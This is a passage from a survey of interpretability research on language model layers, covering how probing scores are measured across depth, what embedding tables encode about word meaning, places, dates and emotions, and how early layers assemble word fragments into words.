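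Kunz and Kuhlmann tested the metrics on two pairs of tasks, where one task in each pair should need more processing than the other. For the first pair, they split part-of-speech tagging by whether a word has its most frequent tag. If "love" is usually a verb in the data, its verb uses go in one group and its noun uses in the other. They expected the less frequent tags to emerge later, because the word alone suggests the wrong tag.

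The second pair concerns sentence structure. In "The dog chased the cat", the second "the" depends on "cat", which depends on "chased". In one task, the probe predicts the position of the word's parent ("cat", one place to the right). In the other, it predicts the position of the grandparent ("chased", one place to the left). Finding the grandparent seems to require finding the parent first, so they expected the grandparent's position to emerge later.

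They trained small non-linear probes with 64 hidden units on data from 1,000 sentences per language. The models were seven 12-block BERTs, one each for Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. These are the averages over the seven:

| Task | Best layer | Layer with largest conditional gain | Share of gain from layer 1 | Share from layers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag | 3.6 | 2.1 | 24% | 76% |
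| Other tags | 6.1 | 1.3 | 35% | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 20% | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 16% | 61% |

Both pairs emerge in the expected order when measured by the best layer. When the measure is the largest gain, the tagging pair reverses, and the less frequent tags emerge first. These tags depend on context, which the model can first use in the first block. The most frequent tags already score much higher at layer 0, so their later gains are small and the position of the largest one is less certain. Parents and grandparents have their largest gains at about the same layer, but a smaller share of the total for grandparents comes from the first layers, so the expected order still holds in a weaker form.

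By the local metrics, the first three layers account for between 61% and 77% of the gain across the four tasks. Scores peak in the middle layers, which had suggested that those layers contribute most of the syntactic information, but they reach those peaks by adding small amounts to the earlier gain. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the features that matter most for these tasks may be surprisingly shallow.

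The models differ widely from the averages. Layer 1 accounted for 52% of the gain on less frequent tags in the Swedish model and 3% in the Turkish one. Neither pair of tasks came out in the same order in all seven models, whether one, two or three early layers were counted. The models differ in their training data as well as in language, so the differences in results can't be attributed to either.

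Emergent information has its own bias, because it counts gains and ignores losses. If a score falls by a point and recovers at the next layer, the recovery counts as new information. Noise along a plateau will therefore be counted as gains in the later layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge that strong oscillations would undermine all their local metrics. Conditioning on the previous layer made little difference in practice. It changed the shares by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average, while the two tasks in a pair typically differed by 11 to 17.

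### When the curve is flat or rises twice

Many real curves have a broad plateau, where the choice of best layer is nearly arbitrary. If the invented scores came from 150 test examples, the standard error at the peak would be about 0.022. Layers 4, 5 and 6 would all be within that distance of the peak, so a different sample could easily have put any of them first. *From Behavior to Mechanism* reports a probe for derailed answers that scored between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. That range covers half the network, and the best layer could fall almost anywhere in it without changing what the curve shows.

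Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, reports each best layer with a range of all layers whose accuracy is within one standard deviation of the peak, based on the variation between test folds. For one probe, which predicted whether Qwen3-1.7B would correctly answer questions about obscure facts, the range covered nearly all 29 layers, so Kazei makes no claim about depth for it. The probe's best layer also scored 2.5 points below a classifier that used only features of the question, so there may have been no signal to locate.

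Plateaus are common for properties of words. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) could identify a word's grammatical form, such as tense or number, with about 0.9 accuracy or higher from nearly every layer of the English models they tested. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that for words in a sentence, selectivity stayed at 80% to 90% of its peak through much of the network. For words in isolation, the peaks were sharper and came later.

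Picking the best layer also inflates its score, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to chance. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by choosing the layer on one part of the data and scoring it on another. Across the 16 models studied, the ordinary peak was 0.001 to 0.019 higher than the corrected score, depending on the task. That is small compared with most gains over layer 0, but enough to decide between neighbouring layers on a plateau.

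Acharya and colleagues also found a curve that no single layer number describes well. They asked models for the last letter of a word and probed the position where the answer would begin. The score rose about 10% through the network and again past the halfway point, where it rose much more in large models than in small ones. The layer with the largest gain can mark only one of these rises, and the centre of mass may fall between them, where the score changes little. For such curves it is better to show the scores at every layer, or to measure the early and late layers separately, as Acharya and colleagues did.

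### Models of different depth

Layer 16 is two thirds of the way through a 24-block model but a fifth of the way through an 80-block one. Researchers therefore often compare models by relative depth, $l/L$, where $L$ is the number of blocks. Tenney and colleagues found that the layers that mattered most for a task sat at roughly the same relative depth in the 12-block and 24-block versions of BERT, which they called a "stretching effect".

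Direct comparisons of the vectors support this scaling. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, trained a linear map from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the deeper 14B model. The maps predicted the larger model's vectors best when the two layers were at the same relative depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the deeper model mostly spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

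Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 models from several companies. For each of 2,048 web texts, they found the ten other texts with the most similar vectors at a given layer, then measured how much these sets of neighbours overlapped between layers of different models. The overlap was greatest between layers at roughly proportional depths.

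The early layers were an exception. Wolfram and Schein found that the first 15 to 20 layers generally matched one to one across models, while the middle layers of large models corresponded to far fewer layers in small ones. They suggest that every model needs to parse its input, whatever its size. If so, properties that emerge early are more safely compared by layer number than by percentage of depth. A step that takes the first four blocks ends at 12.5% of the depth of the 32-block Mistral-7B but at 5% of the depth of the 80-block Llama-3.1-70B, so percentages would make the larger model appear to finish sooner.

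## What the embedding layer already contains

Researchers use "embedding" for several different vectors, and a result about one may not hold for the others. When a name such as "Ouagadougou" is split into several tokens, a probe on the last token's vector at layer 0 shows only what can be learned from the final fragment. A probe on the mean of the name's input embeddings shows what the model's embedding table holds about all the fragments together.

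GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText are methods separate from any language model that give each word one vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it in a large collection of text. If a probe succeeds on GloVe vectors, word statistics are enough to predict the property, but a given model's embedding table may hold more or less than GloVe does. The output of a text-embedding model also differs from the embedding layer, because it is computed after all the layers. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports chronological and geographic order in such outputs, so its results aren't evidence about layer 0.

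### Word meanings in the table

The layers need distinct embedding vectors to tell tokens apart, but a transformer's design doesn't require those vectors to carry meaning. In *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, Grindrod (2024) connects this possibility to a position in the philosophy of language that François Recanati calls meaning eliminativism. On this view, words have no stored meanings, and listeners work out what a word means on each occasion from other knowledge, such as memories of its past uses. The counterpart in a language model would be an embedding table that holds only placeholders, with the layers supplying all the semantic information.

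Grindrod and Grindrod give a reason to take seriously the possibility that the layers add semantic information missing from the embedding table. RoBERTa-base's table has only 768 numbers for each token, and these have to cover spelling and grammar as well as meaning, while the model's layers have tens of millions of weights.

An eliminativist could accept that the embedding table is full of semantic patterns but still deny that its vectors are meanings, calling them summaries of past use. Grindrod replies that attention takes in vectors and outputs vectors of the same kind. Anyone who rejects the input vectors for this reason must also reject the contextual ones, which leaves the model with no meanings at any layer. Grindrod assumes that the contextual vectors do represent meanings, so how much semantic information the table holds is an empirical question. In BERT's table, the nearest neighbour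 of "horse" is "horses" (similarity 0.68), followed by "dog" (0.43), "cattle" (0.38) and "cow" (0.37).

Grindrod and Grindrod examined RoBERTa-base's whole table. They sorted its vectors into 200 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of 200 centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. They set aside 74 clusters that held only symbols and word fragments or just a few tokens. From the rest, they list 67 as the clearer cases of clusters united by meaning. These are six of them:

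| Their description | Tokens nearest the centre |
|---|---|
| Smell | smell, smelled, smells, scent, aroma |
| Body parts | legs, knee, neck, thigh, muscles |
| Division | split, divided, separated, separating, divide |
| Positive terms | incredible, fantastic, remarkable, amazing, magnificent |
| Negative terms | horrible, bizarre, ridiculous, disgusting, terrible |
| Political names | Trump, Obama, Putin, Tillerson, Clinton |

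The last cluster reflects a fact about the world more than the meaning of a word. Grindrod and Grindrod note that the two are hard to separate in such models. Other clusters were based on capitalisation, part of speech or endings such as "-ing". Shravan also found clustering by typography in the embedding tables of six trained models.

People can find a theme in many lists of words, so the statistical test in the second half of the study is stronger evidence. Grindrod and Grindrod took human ratings of five properties and checked whether the ratings within each cluster differed from those of the vocabulary as a whole. They gave each rating to only one token, so that "dog" and "Dog" would not both be counted.

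For valence, meaning how pleasant a word is, they rounded the ratings down to whole numbers, which gave eight categories. Let $p_j$ be the share of all rated words in category $j$. If a cluster has $m$ rated words, $C_j$ of them in category $j$, the probability of drawing exactly these counts at random is

$$P(C \mid p) = \frac{m!}{C_1!\,C_2!\cdots C_8!}\prod_{j=1}^{8} p_j^{\,C_j}.$$

They compared this value with the values for 100,000 random draws of the same size. A cluster counted as sensitive to the property if fewer than about 5 in 100,000 random draws would be as improbable. The cluster of negative terms contained 340 rated words, of which 270 (79%) had a valence below 4, compared with 18% of all rated words. The natural logarithm of its probability was −354.7, far below the range of the random draws.

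| Property | Rated tokens | Sensitive clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 8,751 | 27 |
| Concreteness | 12,334 | 60 |
| Iconicity (the form resembles the meaning, as in "fizzle") | 8,909 | 9 |
| Taboo | 1,085 | 6 |
| Age at which people learn the word | 10,574 | 36 |

Of the 200 clusters, 73 were sensitive to at least one of the five properties. Chance alone would produce one or more false positives in only about one such study in twenty.

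The test can rule out chance, but not other explanations. Adverbs are rarely concrete, so a cluster of adverbs will differ from the whole vocabulary in concreteness for purely grammatical reasons. Grindrod and Grindrod doubt the iconicity result because short words may be more iconic and the clusters may reflect word length. They also discount two of the taboo clusters, which had one rated word each, and one of the age-of-acquisition clusters.

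Grammar can't explain the separation by valence, because the words at the centres of the negative and positive clusters are all adjectives. This is strong evidence against the placeholder hypothesis for RoBERTa-base, but it doesn't establish how much of a word's meaning is in the embedding table, or whether the layers use it.

### Models without a meaningful table

Grindrod and Grindrod go further and conclude that language models require a store of word meanings. One can test this by training a model whose embedding table contains no word meanings, as Bochkov (2026) did in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* with models of about 1.7 billion parameters. Bochkov represented each of the 49,152 tokens by its 16-digit binary number, repeated 128 times to fill the model's width of 2,048. These codes stayed fixed throughout training, so they identified the tokens without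 encoding their meanings.

The four models with fixed codes still learned language. On LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, they scored 42.3% to 44.5%, against 47.7% for a model with a learned table. The gap was smaller on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, where they scored 70.5% to 71.5% against 72.7%. One of the four had an extra block that restored about two thirds of the lost weights, but it still scored below the model with the learned table.

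Bochkov trained each of these models only once. In a smaller experiment with three runs per version, the fixed codes had a slightly lower (better) perplexity than the learned table, 2.36 against 2.44. An earlier paper, *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (Bochkov, 2025), used images of the written characters as fixed vectors and found almost the same training curves as with a learned table. The fixed-vector models scored 22.3% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, against 11.4% for the learned-table models, but both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the difference is weak evidence.

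An embedding table that encodes meaning can therefore help a model, but it isn't necessary. The models with fixed codes may instead store word meanings in the weights of their early blocks, so this doesn't show that eliminativism is right.

The table's contents may also reflect its use in predicting tokens. Some models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, use one table both to look up input tokens and to score candidates for the next token, which is called weight tying. Lopardo and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that the output role shapes a shared table more than the input role does. RoBERTa-base also ties its tables, so some of its clusters may exist because they help the model predict words. Llama-2 and Pythia, the models in the comparison that follows, have separate input and output tables.

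### Places and dates before any block has run

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, asked whether language models learn more than superficial statistics. They ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through Llama-2, then trained linear probes on the vector at each name's last token to predict a place's latitude and longitude or a figure's year of death. $R^2$ rose through the first half of the network and then levelled off. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 0.88 for places and 0.79 for years of death at 60% depth. Non-linear probes did little better. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have the "basic ingredients of a world model".

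Their curves start at layer 1, so they leave open how much a probe could read from the embeddings. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with the same names, the same split into training and test data, and the same type of probe. These are the $R^2$ values on the held-out names:

| Representation | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over the name | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
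| Word2Vec, average over the name | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0, last token | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama-2-7B, input mean | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, selected layer (24) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8B, input mean | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-2.8B, selected layer (24 or 28) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Barenholtz selected the layers on separate validation data. The probes on Llama-2 had 4,096 inputs and those on GloVe had 300, but this explains little of the difference, because $R^2$ was still 0.86, 0.87 and 0.76 with Llama-2's vectors reduced to 300 dimensions.

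The last token alone works surprisingly well for places, even though 97% of the names span more than one token in Pythia's tokeniser. One reason may be that place names have typical endings. Grindrod and Grindrod found a cluster in RoBERTa's embedding table containing "ville", "ley" and "ford", which are more common in some countries than in others. The last token of a person's name contains less information about when that person lived, and averaging over the whole name raises $R^2$ from 0.31 to 0.52.

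Llama-2's $R^2$ rises by a further 0.35 for latitude, 0.28 for longitude and 0.26 for year of death from the input mean to the selected layer. Barenholtz infers that most of this gain doesn't come from assembling names from fragments. The comparison supports only the weaker conclusion that having all the fragments available isn't enough. The early layers may add a lot when they combine the fragments into a vector for the city, which averaging them doesn't do.

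### What a ratio of two scores means

The input mean reaches 60% of the selected layer's $R^2$ for latitude, 68% for longitude and 67% for year of death. For the last token at layer 0, the ratios are 56%, 64% and 40%. It's tempting to conclude that the embedding table holds about two thirds of the model's information about where places are, but $R^2$ measures something else:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{Var}(T)}.$$

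For latitude, the input mean leaves 47% of the variance unexplained, compared with 12% for the selected layer. The root-mean-square error is therefore about twice as large for the input mean ($\sqrt{0.47/0.12} \approx 2.0$).

The scores can also be converted to bits. If a probe's errors follow a normal distribution, the usable information is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{1}{1-R^2},$$

which gives 0.54 bits for the input mean and 1.53 bits for the selected layer. On this scale the ratio is 36%, although the scores are the same ones that gave 60%. Neither figure is a share of the mutual information, because the name already determines the place.

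### Countries and centuries

Coarse information is also enough for a high $R^2$. Guessing the average coordinates of each place's country gives 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Guessing the average year for each person's century gives almost exactly 1, because the dates span nearly 2,800 years.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem themselves. A model might store only a separate feature for each country. The probe could then multiply each feature by the country's coordinates and add up the results, in which case the geography would come from the probe's training labels.

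To measure ordering within countries, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated the remainders. For latitude, the correlation was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B's selected layer, 0.10 for its input mean and 0.06 for GloVe. Within centuries, no representation's correlation exceeded 0.12. Most of the gain across the layers therefore comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century.

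However, the figure of 0.35 understates how much geographic information Llama-2's vectors hold. Barenholtz subtracted the part of each place's vector that its country could linearly predict and trained a new probe on the remainder. This probe ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. A probe for worldwide coordinates gains little from this information, because differences between countries make up nearly all the variance.

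Another way to test for a map is to leave whole countries out of the probe's training data. Gurnee and Tegmark did this one country at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, the average rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the probe had never seen the country. The predictions put the held-out countries in roughly the right direction from the rest of the world, but not in the right position.

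Barenholtz held out whole continents, which also removed neighbouring countries from the training data. Every representation did worse than guessing the mean, with an $R^2$ of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude in Llama-2-7B. When Barenholtz held out periods of history instead, Llama-2 reached an $R^2$ of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while the static vectors all scored below zero, so on this test the models' advantage goes beyond sorting names into familiar groups.

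### When the vector belongs to one place or person

Averaging the vectors for "George" and "Washington" mixes the associations of every George and every Washington. To test how much identifying the right person or place matters, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector. It learns the vector from the words around links to the article and from the articles connected to it. The next comparison covers only names that have such a vector, which are 89% of the places and 63% of the people. These names are easier for every method.

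| Representation | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error | $R^2$, year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
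| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors have nearly the same $R^2$ as Pythia on places and come close to Llama-2 on years of death. But Pythia's median error on places is less than half that of the article vectors. The $R^2$ values can still be similar because $R^2$ uses squared errors, which give a few very large misses enough weight to cancel out better accuracy on most places.

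The article vectors also have two advantages. Each is already matched to the right place or person, which a transformer has to work out from the name, and they were trained on the encyclopedia from which Gurnee and Tegmark drew much of their data. Barenholtz therefore treats them as proof that fixed associations can support most of the probe's performance once it is clear who or what the name refers to. The vectors don't show that any model's embedding table contains these associations.

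### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz applied the same approach to two studies of inner states, using GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. The first, by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, reported that 25 language models represent pain along a single direction. Its main set of 200 sentences included pain sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:" and controls about fear, other negative emotions and neutral situations. The pain direction is the average vector of the pain sentences minus that of the controls, after removing the main ways the controls vary among themselves.

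The measure is AUC, the probability that a random pain sentence scores higher than a random control, so 0.5 is chance. On held-out sentences, the language models reached 0.91 to 1.00, and averages of static vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88. In an independent review, the best keyword method had reached 0.73, and the reviewers concluded that the separation was not lexical. Barenholtz's result shows that keywords were too weak a baseline for that conclusion.

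The static vectors did much worse at distinguishing pain from intense positive experiences, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71, whereas Tagliabue and colleagues report that all the language models separated the two. Intensity may therefore account for part of what the static vectors capture.

The second study, by Sofroniew and colleagues, found directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The stories used to find them were meant to convey an emotion without naming it, so that the directions would capture the concept rather than the word. Since the original stories are not public, Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written to the same instructions. Averaged static vectors separated each emotion from the others with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. With all twelve emotions as options, accuracy was 41% to 51%, compared with 8% for uniform guessing.

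Barenholtz also built directions using only the static vectors for the emotion words, without the stories. One example is the vector for "sad" minus the average of the other emotion words. These directions identified the right emotion in 28% to 33% of cases. Leaving out the word for an emotion doesn't remove the vocabulary that usually accompanies it. Results were similar on text written by people. On Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, the AUC was 0.79 to 0.82, and it fell by only about 0.01 when Barenholtz removed every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym.

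These results weaken the argument that decoding an emotion from examples that don't name it reveals an abstract concept. They don't show how much Claude's layers add, because Barenholtz didn't have the original stories or a language model's scores on the replacements. They also come from separately trained word vectors, not Claude's embedding table.

### What averaged vectors cannot test

An average of word embeddings discards word order and uses the same vector for "sharp" in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". This baseline therefore lacks any ability that depends on word order or on a word's sense in context. Its scores are a lower limit on what word associations can achieve, since a better summary of the same associations might score higher.

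Sofroniew and colleagues also used scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays almost the same. In an invented example, a hiker is missing and only the number of days without contact increases. If the model's fear score rises steadily with that number, the story's vocabulary can't be the reason. Barenholtz thinks evidence about the model itself is most likely to come from such tests and from experiments that change a model's internal vectors.

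Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons in Llama-2 whose activity follows the date or location of whatever the text names, and ran a few experiments in which they changed that activity. When they held one date neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared. Setting one location neuron to zero hurt predictions most in passages about climate types. For another location neuron, the passages with the worst effects were mostly about Europe. These experiments show that the network uses these neurons, which scores on static vectors could not confirm or refute. But the neurons are deep in the network, around layer 20 of 32, so the experiments don't show how much of the information was already in the embeddings.

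### How word statistics can produce a map

Static vectors come from counts of which words appear together, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how such counts can produce a calendar, a timeline or a map. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ appear close together. Word2Vec and similar methods choose vectors whose dot products approximate a matrix that is roughly

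$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}.$$

An entry of the matrix $M$ is positive when two words appear together more often than they would by chance. The word vectors first capture the strongest patterns in $M$, which are its leading eigenvectors. Each eigenvector has one number per word, and multiplying it by $M$ only rescales it.

Now suppose that for the twelve months, $M_{ij}$ depends only on how far apart two months are, so that March and April are as closely associated as September and October. If $x_i$ is the time of year, then $M_{ij} = C(x_i - x_j)$, where $C$ is the same in both directions. Give each month the value $\cos(kx_j)$, with $k$ chosen so that a whole number of waves fits into the year. Multiplying by $M$ gives

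$$\sum_j C(x_i - x_j)\cos(kx_j) = \Big[\sum_u C(u)\cos(ku)\Big]\cos(kx_i).$$

The bracket is the same for every month, so the multiplication only rescales the wave. The wave is therefore an eigenvector, and so is the sine. When the association fades smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the most weight. The two main coordinates of each month are then the cosine and sine of its time of year, which place the months on a circle.

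Years and places don't wrap around in this way, so they form open curves and sheets, which are still made up of waves. A linear probe can recover a date or a latitude by adding the waves in the right proportions. For the simpler case that wraps around, Karkada and colleagues proved that with the $r$ strongest components the squared error falls at least about as fast as $r^{-1/D}$, where $D$ is 1 for a timeline and 2 for a map. A map therefore needs more components than a timeline to guarantee the same accuracy.

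This may also explain part of the failure on held-out continents. A sum of waves that matches longitude across the training data may not match it elsewhere. So a probe could fail on an unseen continent even if the vectors had the right layout, and Barenholtz's test can't rule out that they form a map.

Karkada and colleagues deleted all the co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia counts, and the months (excluding "May") still formed a circle in the right order in vectors with 1,000 dimensions. Other words indicate the season, since "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August". Barenholtz found similar clues for places. The vectors of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising", and those of western places were closer to the names of American universities.

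Gurnee and Tegmark contrasted superficial statistics with representations of the real world, but if nearby places share vocabulary, those statistics contain some information about where places are. For most places in their data, that information seems to be coarse, since GloVe orders places within a country poorly.

The proofs apply to word-vector methods and not to transformers, though Karkada and colleagues also found the predicted shapes in the internal vectors of language models. In one case, the layers improved on the static arrangement. "May" is both a month and a common verb, and both meanings share one row in the table. When the prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer.

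## How the first layers turn word fragments into words

A word that the tokeniser splits has no row of its own in the embedding table. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2's tokeniser splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these fragments means "north" or "east", and each fragment's row is shared with every other word that contains it. Capital letters also change the split, so "Hawaii" has two tokens with a capital and four without. At layer 0 the model has vectors only for the fragments, so later layers have to build the word's meaning at one position before a probe can read it there.

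*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) proposes a table that gives frequent sequences of tokens their own static vectors. This could avoid the problem, but standard transformers don't have such a table.

If adding the fragments' vectors already gave the word's vector, the layers would have little to do. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, tested this on 3,432 English words that exist as single tokens in six models but can also be spelled with two other tokens, such as "limit" with "li" and "mit". They ran each fragment through the model separately and added the two vectors at every layer. They used 2,745 of the words to fit a rotation from the sums to the whole-word vectors. For the other 687, they counted how often the whole-word vector nearest to the rotated sum was the right one.

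The answer depended on the model. In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, the sums matched the words well throughout the network, and in Falcon and Qwen2.5 they matched well until the later layers. In Llama 3 and 3.1, they matched moderately at the embedding layer and hardly at all after that. When Peng and colleagues ran both fragments through Llama together, so that attention could connect them, the sums matched well in the middle layers. A sum may match its word just because they share spelling, so a good match doesn't prove that the fragments already contain the word's meaning.

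### An inner lexicon

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of detokenisation to 2022, when researchers found early-layer neurons that respond to whole words such as "Libertarian", which their tokeniser had split into "Libert" and "arian".

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for the same process across thousands of words, mainly in Llama-2-7B. They first tested whether the vector at a word's last token shows that the fragments form a real word. For comparison, they made nonwords by shuffling the fragments of 10,000 real words while keeping typical endings such as "ing" in place. A classifier that compares each vector with its four nearest neighbours was close to chance in the first layers and reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. It reached only 61% at the second-to-last token of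 longer words, so the result depends on the word being complete rather than on common sequences of fragments.

Next, they split words that normally have a single token into fragments, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the vector at the last fragment with every row of the embedding table. At layer 15, the nearest row was the intact word's in more than 80% of cases. When they introduced typos instead, the model still recovered the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time.

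Words that always have several tokens have no row to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the last token and inserted it into a new prompt, in which they asked the model to repeat a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2 wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input during training. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model has an inner lexicon, a store of words that is larger than its token vocabulary but doesn't cover every word.

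Repeating a word requires its spelling and not its meaning, so a vector that merely listed the fragments could pass this test. A second use of the same vectors is more informative. Kaplan and colleagues added multi-token words to Llama-2's vocabulary and built the new rows from the assembled vectors. In a rival version, they averaged the embeddings of the fragments. Both versions received the same short training of a few added matrices, with the rest of the model frozen. These are the accuracies at predicting the next token:

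| Text | Original vocabulary | New rows from assembled vectors | New rows from averaged fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 52.2% | 51.9% | 47.3% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 51.7% | 51.1% | 47.9% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

The assembled vectors worked almost as well as the original tokens. The averages did not, and they worked very badly in Arabic, where tokenisers tend to split words into many fragments, so the early layers evidently do more than collect the fragments in one place.

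### What happens to the fragments

Feucht and colleagues found evidence for the inner lexicon when they trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to predict the current token and its neighbours from a single vector. At the last token of names and multi-token words, the probes' accuracy on the current and previous tokens fell sharply in the early layers. It did not fall this way at other tokens, including the first and middle tokens of the same names. They had expected the last token of a name to hold information about the tokens before it, so that the vector at "Wars" in "Star Wars" would also encode "Star".

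They call this token erasure, but the fragments are only harder to read from the vector, which still identifies every fragment according to the uniqueness result of Nikolaou and colleagues. The drop still fits the idea that the early layers replace a list of fragments with a vector for the word.

To find out which sequences a model treats as units, Feucht and colleagues turned the drop into a score. For a sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, it is

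$$\psi = \frac{1}{1+2n}\Big(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\;\sum_{i=-2}^{-1} \pm\,\delta(t,i)\Big).$$

Here $\delta(t,i)$ is the drop from layer 2 to layer 10 in the probability that a probe at position $t$ assigns to the correct token $i$ places away. The sign is positive if that token is inside the sequence and negative if it is outside. A sequence scores highly when its own fragments become hard for the probes to recover while the tokens before it stay recoverable.

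On 500 Wikipedia articles, the method recovered about 1,800 sequences from Llama-2-7B, and 44.9% of them were multi-token words or named entities. It missed more than 98% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8B, only 5% of about 900 sequences were words or entities, while others were phrases such as "gold medalists". Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama-3's larger token vocabulary leaves fewer words to assemble, so its units are longer. Erasure may therefore be a sign that the model has assembled a unit, but it's too unreliable to produce a list of the units a model has assembled.

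### How attention and the MLP combine two fragments

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, looked for the components that do the assembling. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they took words that have a single token and split them artificially, which gave them a reference for what the model should arrive at. They call their measure of success canonicity. It is the cosine similarity between the vector at the last fragment and the vector of the intact word, both taken after the second-to-last block:

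$$c = \cos\!\big(h_{\text{split}},\, h_{\text{intact}}\big).$$

Different splits of the same word can lead to very different predictions. After "ad" + "vanced", Llama-2-7B predicts almost the same next tokens as after the intact "advanced", but after "advance" + "d" it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". The top prediction was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

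Busigin and Pinter then paired successful splits with failed ones in two ways:

| Design | Successful split | Failed split | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same last fragment | "po" + "or" (0.91) | "err" + "or" (0.48) | 6,409 |
| Same first fragment | "fo" + "lder" (0.94) | "fo" + "od" (0.51) | 6,254 |

The words "poor" ("po" + "or") and "error" ("err" + "or") end in the same fragment, so the vector at the last position starts out identical in both. Only attention can make the two vectors diverge, by adding information from "po" or "err". When words share their first fragment instead, as "folder" ("fo" + "lder") and "food" ("fo" + "od") do, attention has the same fragment to copy from, so the difference has to come from how the model processes "lder" and "od" at the last position.

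The experiments use activation patching, which means copying an internal vector from one run of the model into another and letting the second run continue. Busigin and Pinter copied vectors from the successful run ("poor") into the failed one ("error") and measured how close the result came to the intact "poor". With $c$ now standing for similarity to that word, the share of the gap that a patch closes is

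$$\frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}.$$

The paper numbers the blocks from zero, so its "Layer 1" is the second block, whose output is layer 2 in our numbering. For pairs with the same last fragment, patching the second block's attention output closed 53% of the gap. Patching any component of the first block had no effect. For pairs with the same first fragment, patching the second block's attention output closed only 1% of the gap, because the attention outputs were already nearly identical (average cosine similarity 0.95), but patching the block's MLP output closed 53%. The two 53% figures come from different sets of pairs, so they can't be added together to account for how the model processes one word.

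Several controls support this reading. An attention vector from an unrelated word closed 8% of the gap. To see whether the effect was specific to fragments, Busigin and Pinter also patched between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that works for both cases, this closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words. The attention patch also raised how often the model's top prediction matched that of the intact word, from 3.5% to 27.6% of cases, while the successful splits reached 60.4%.

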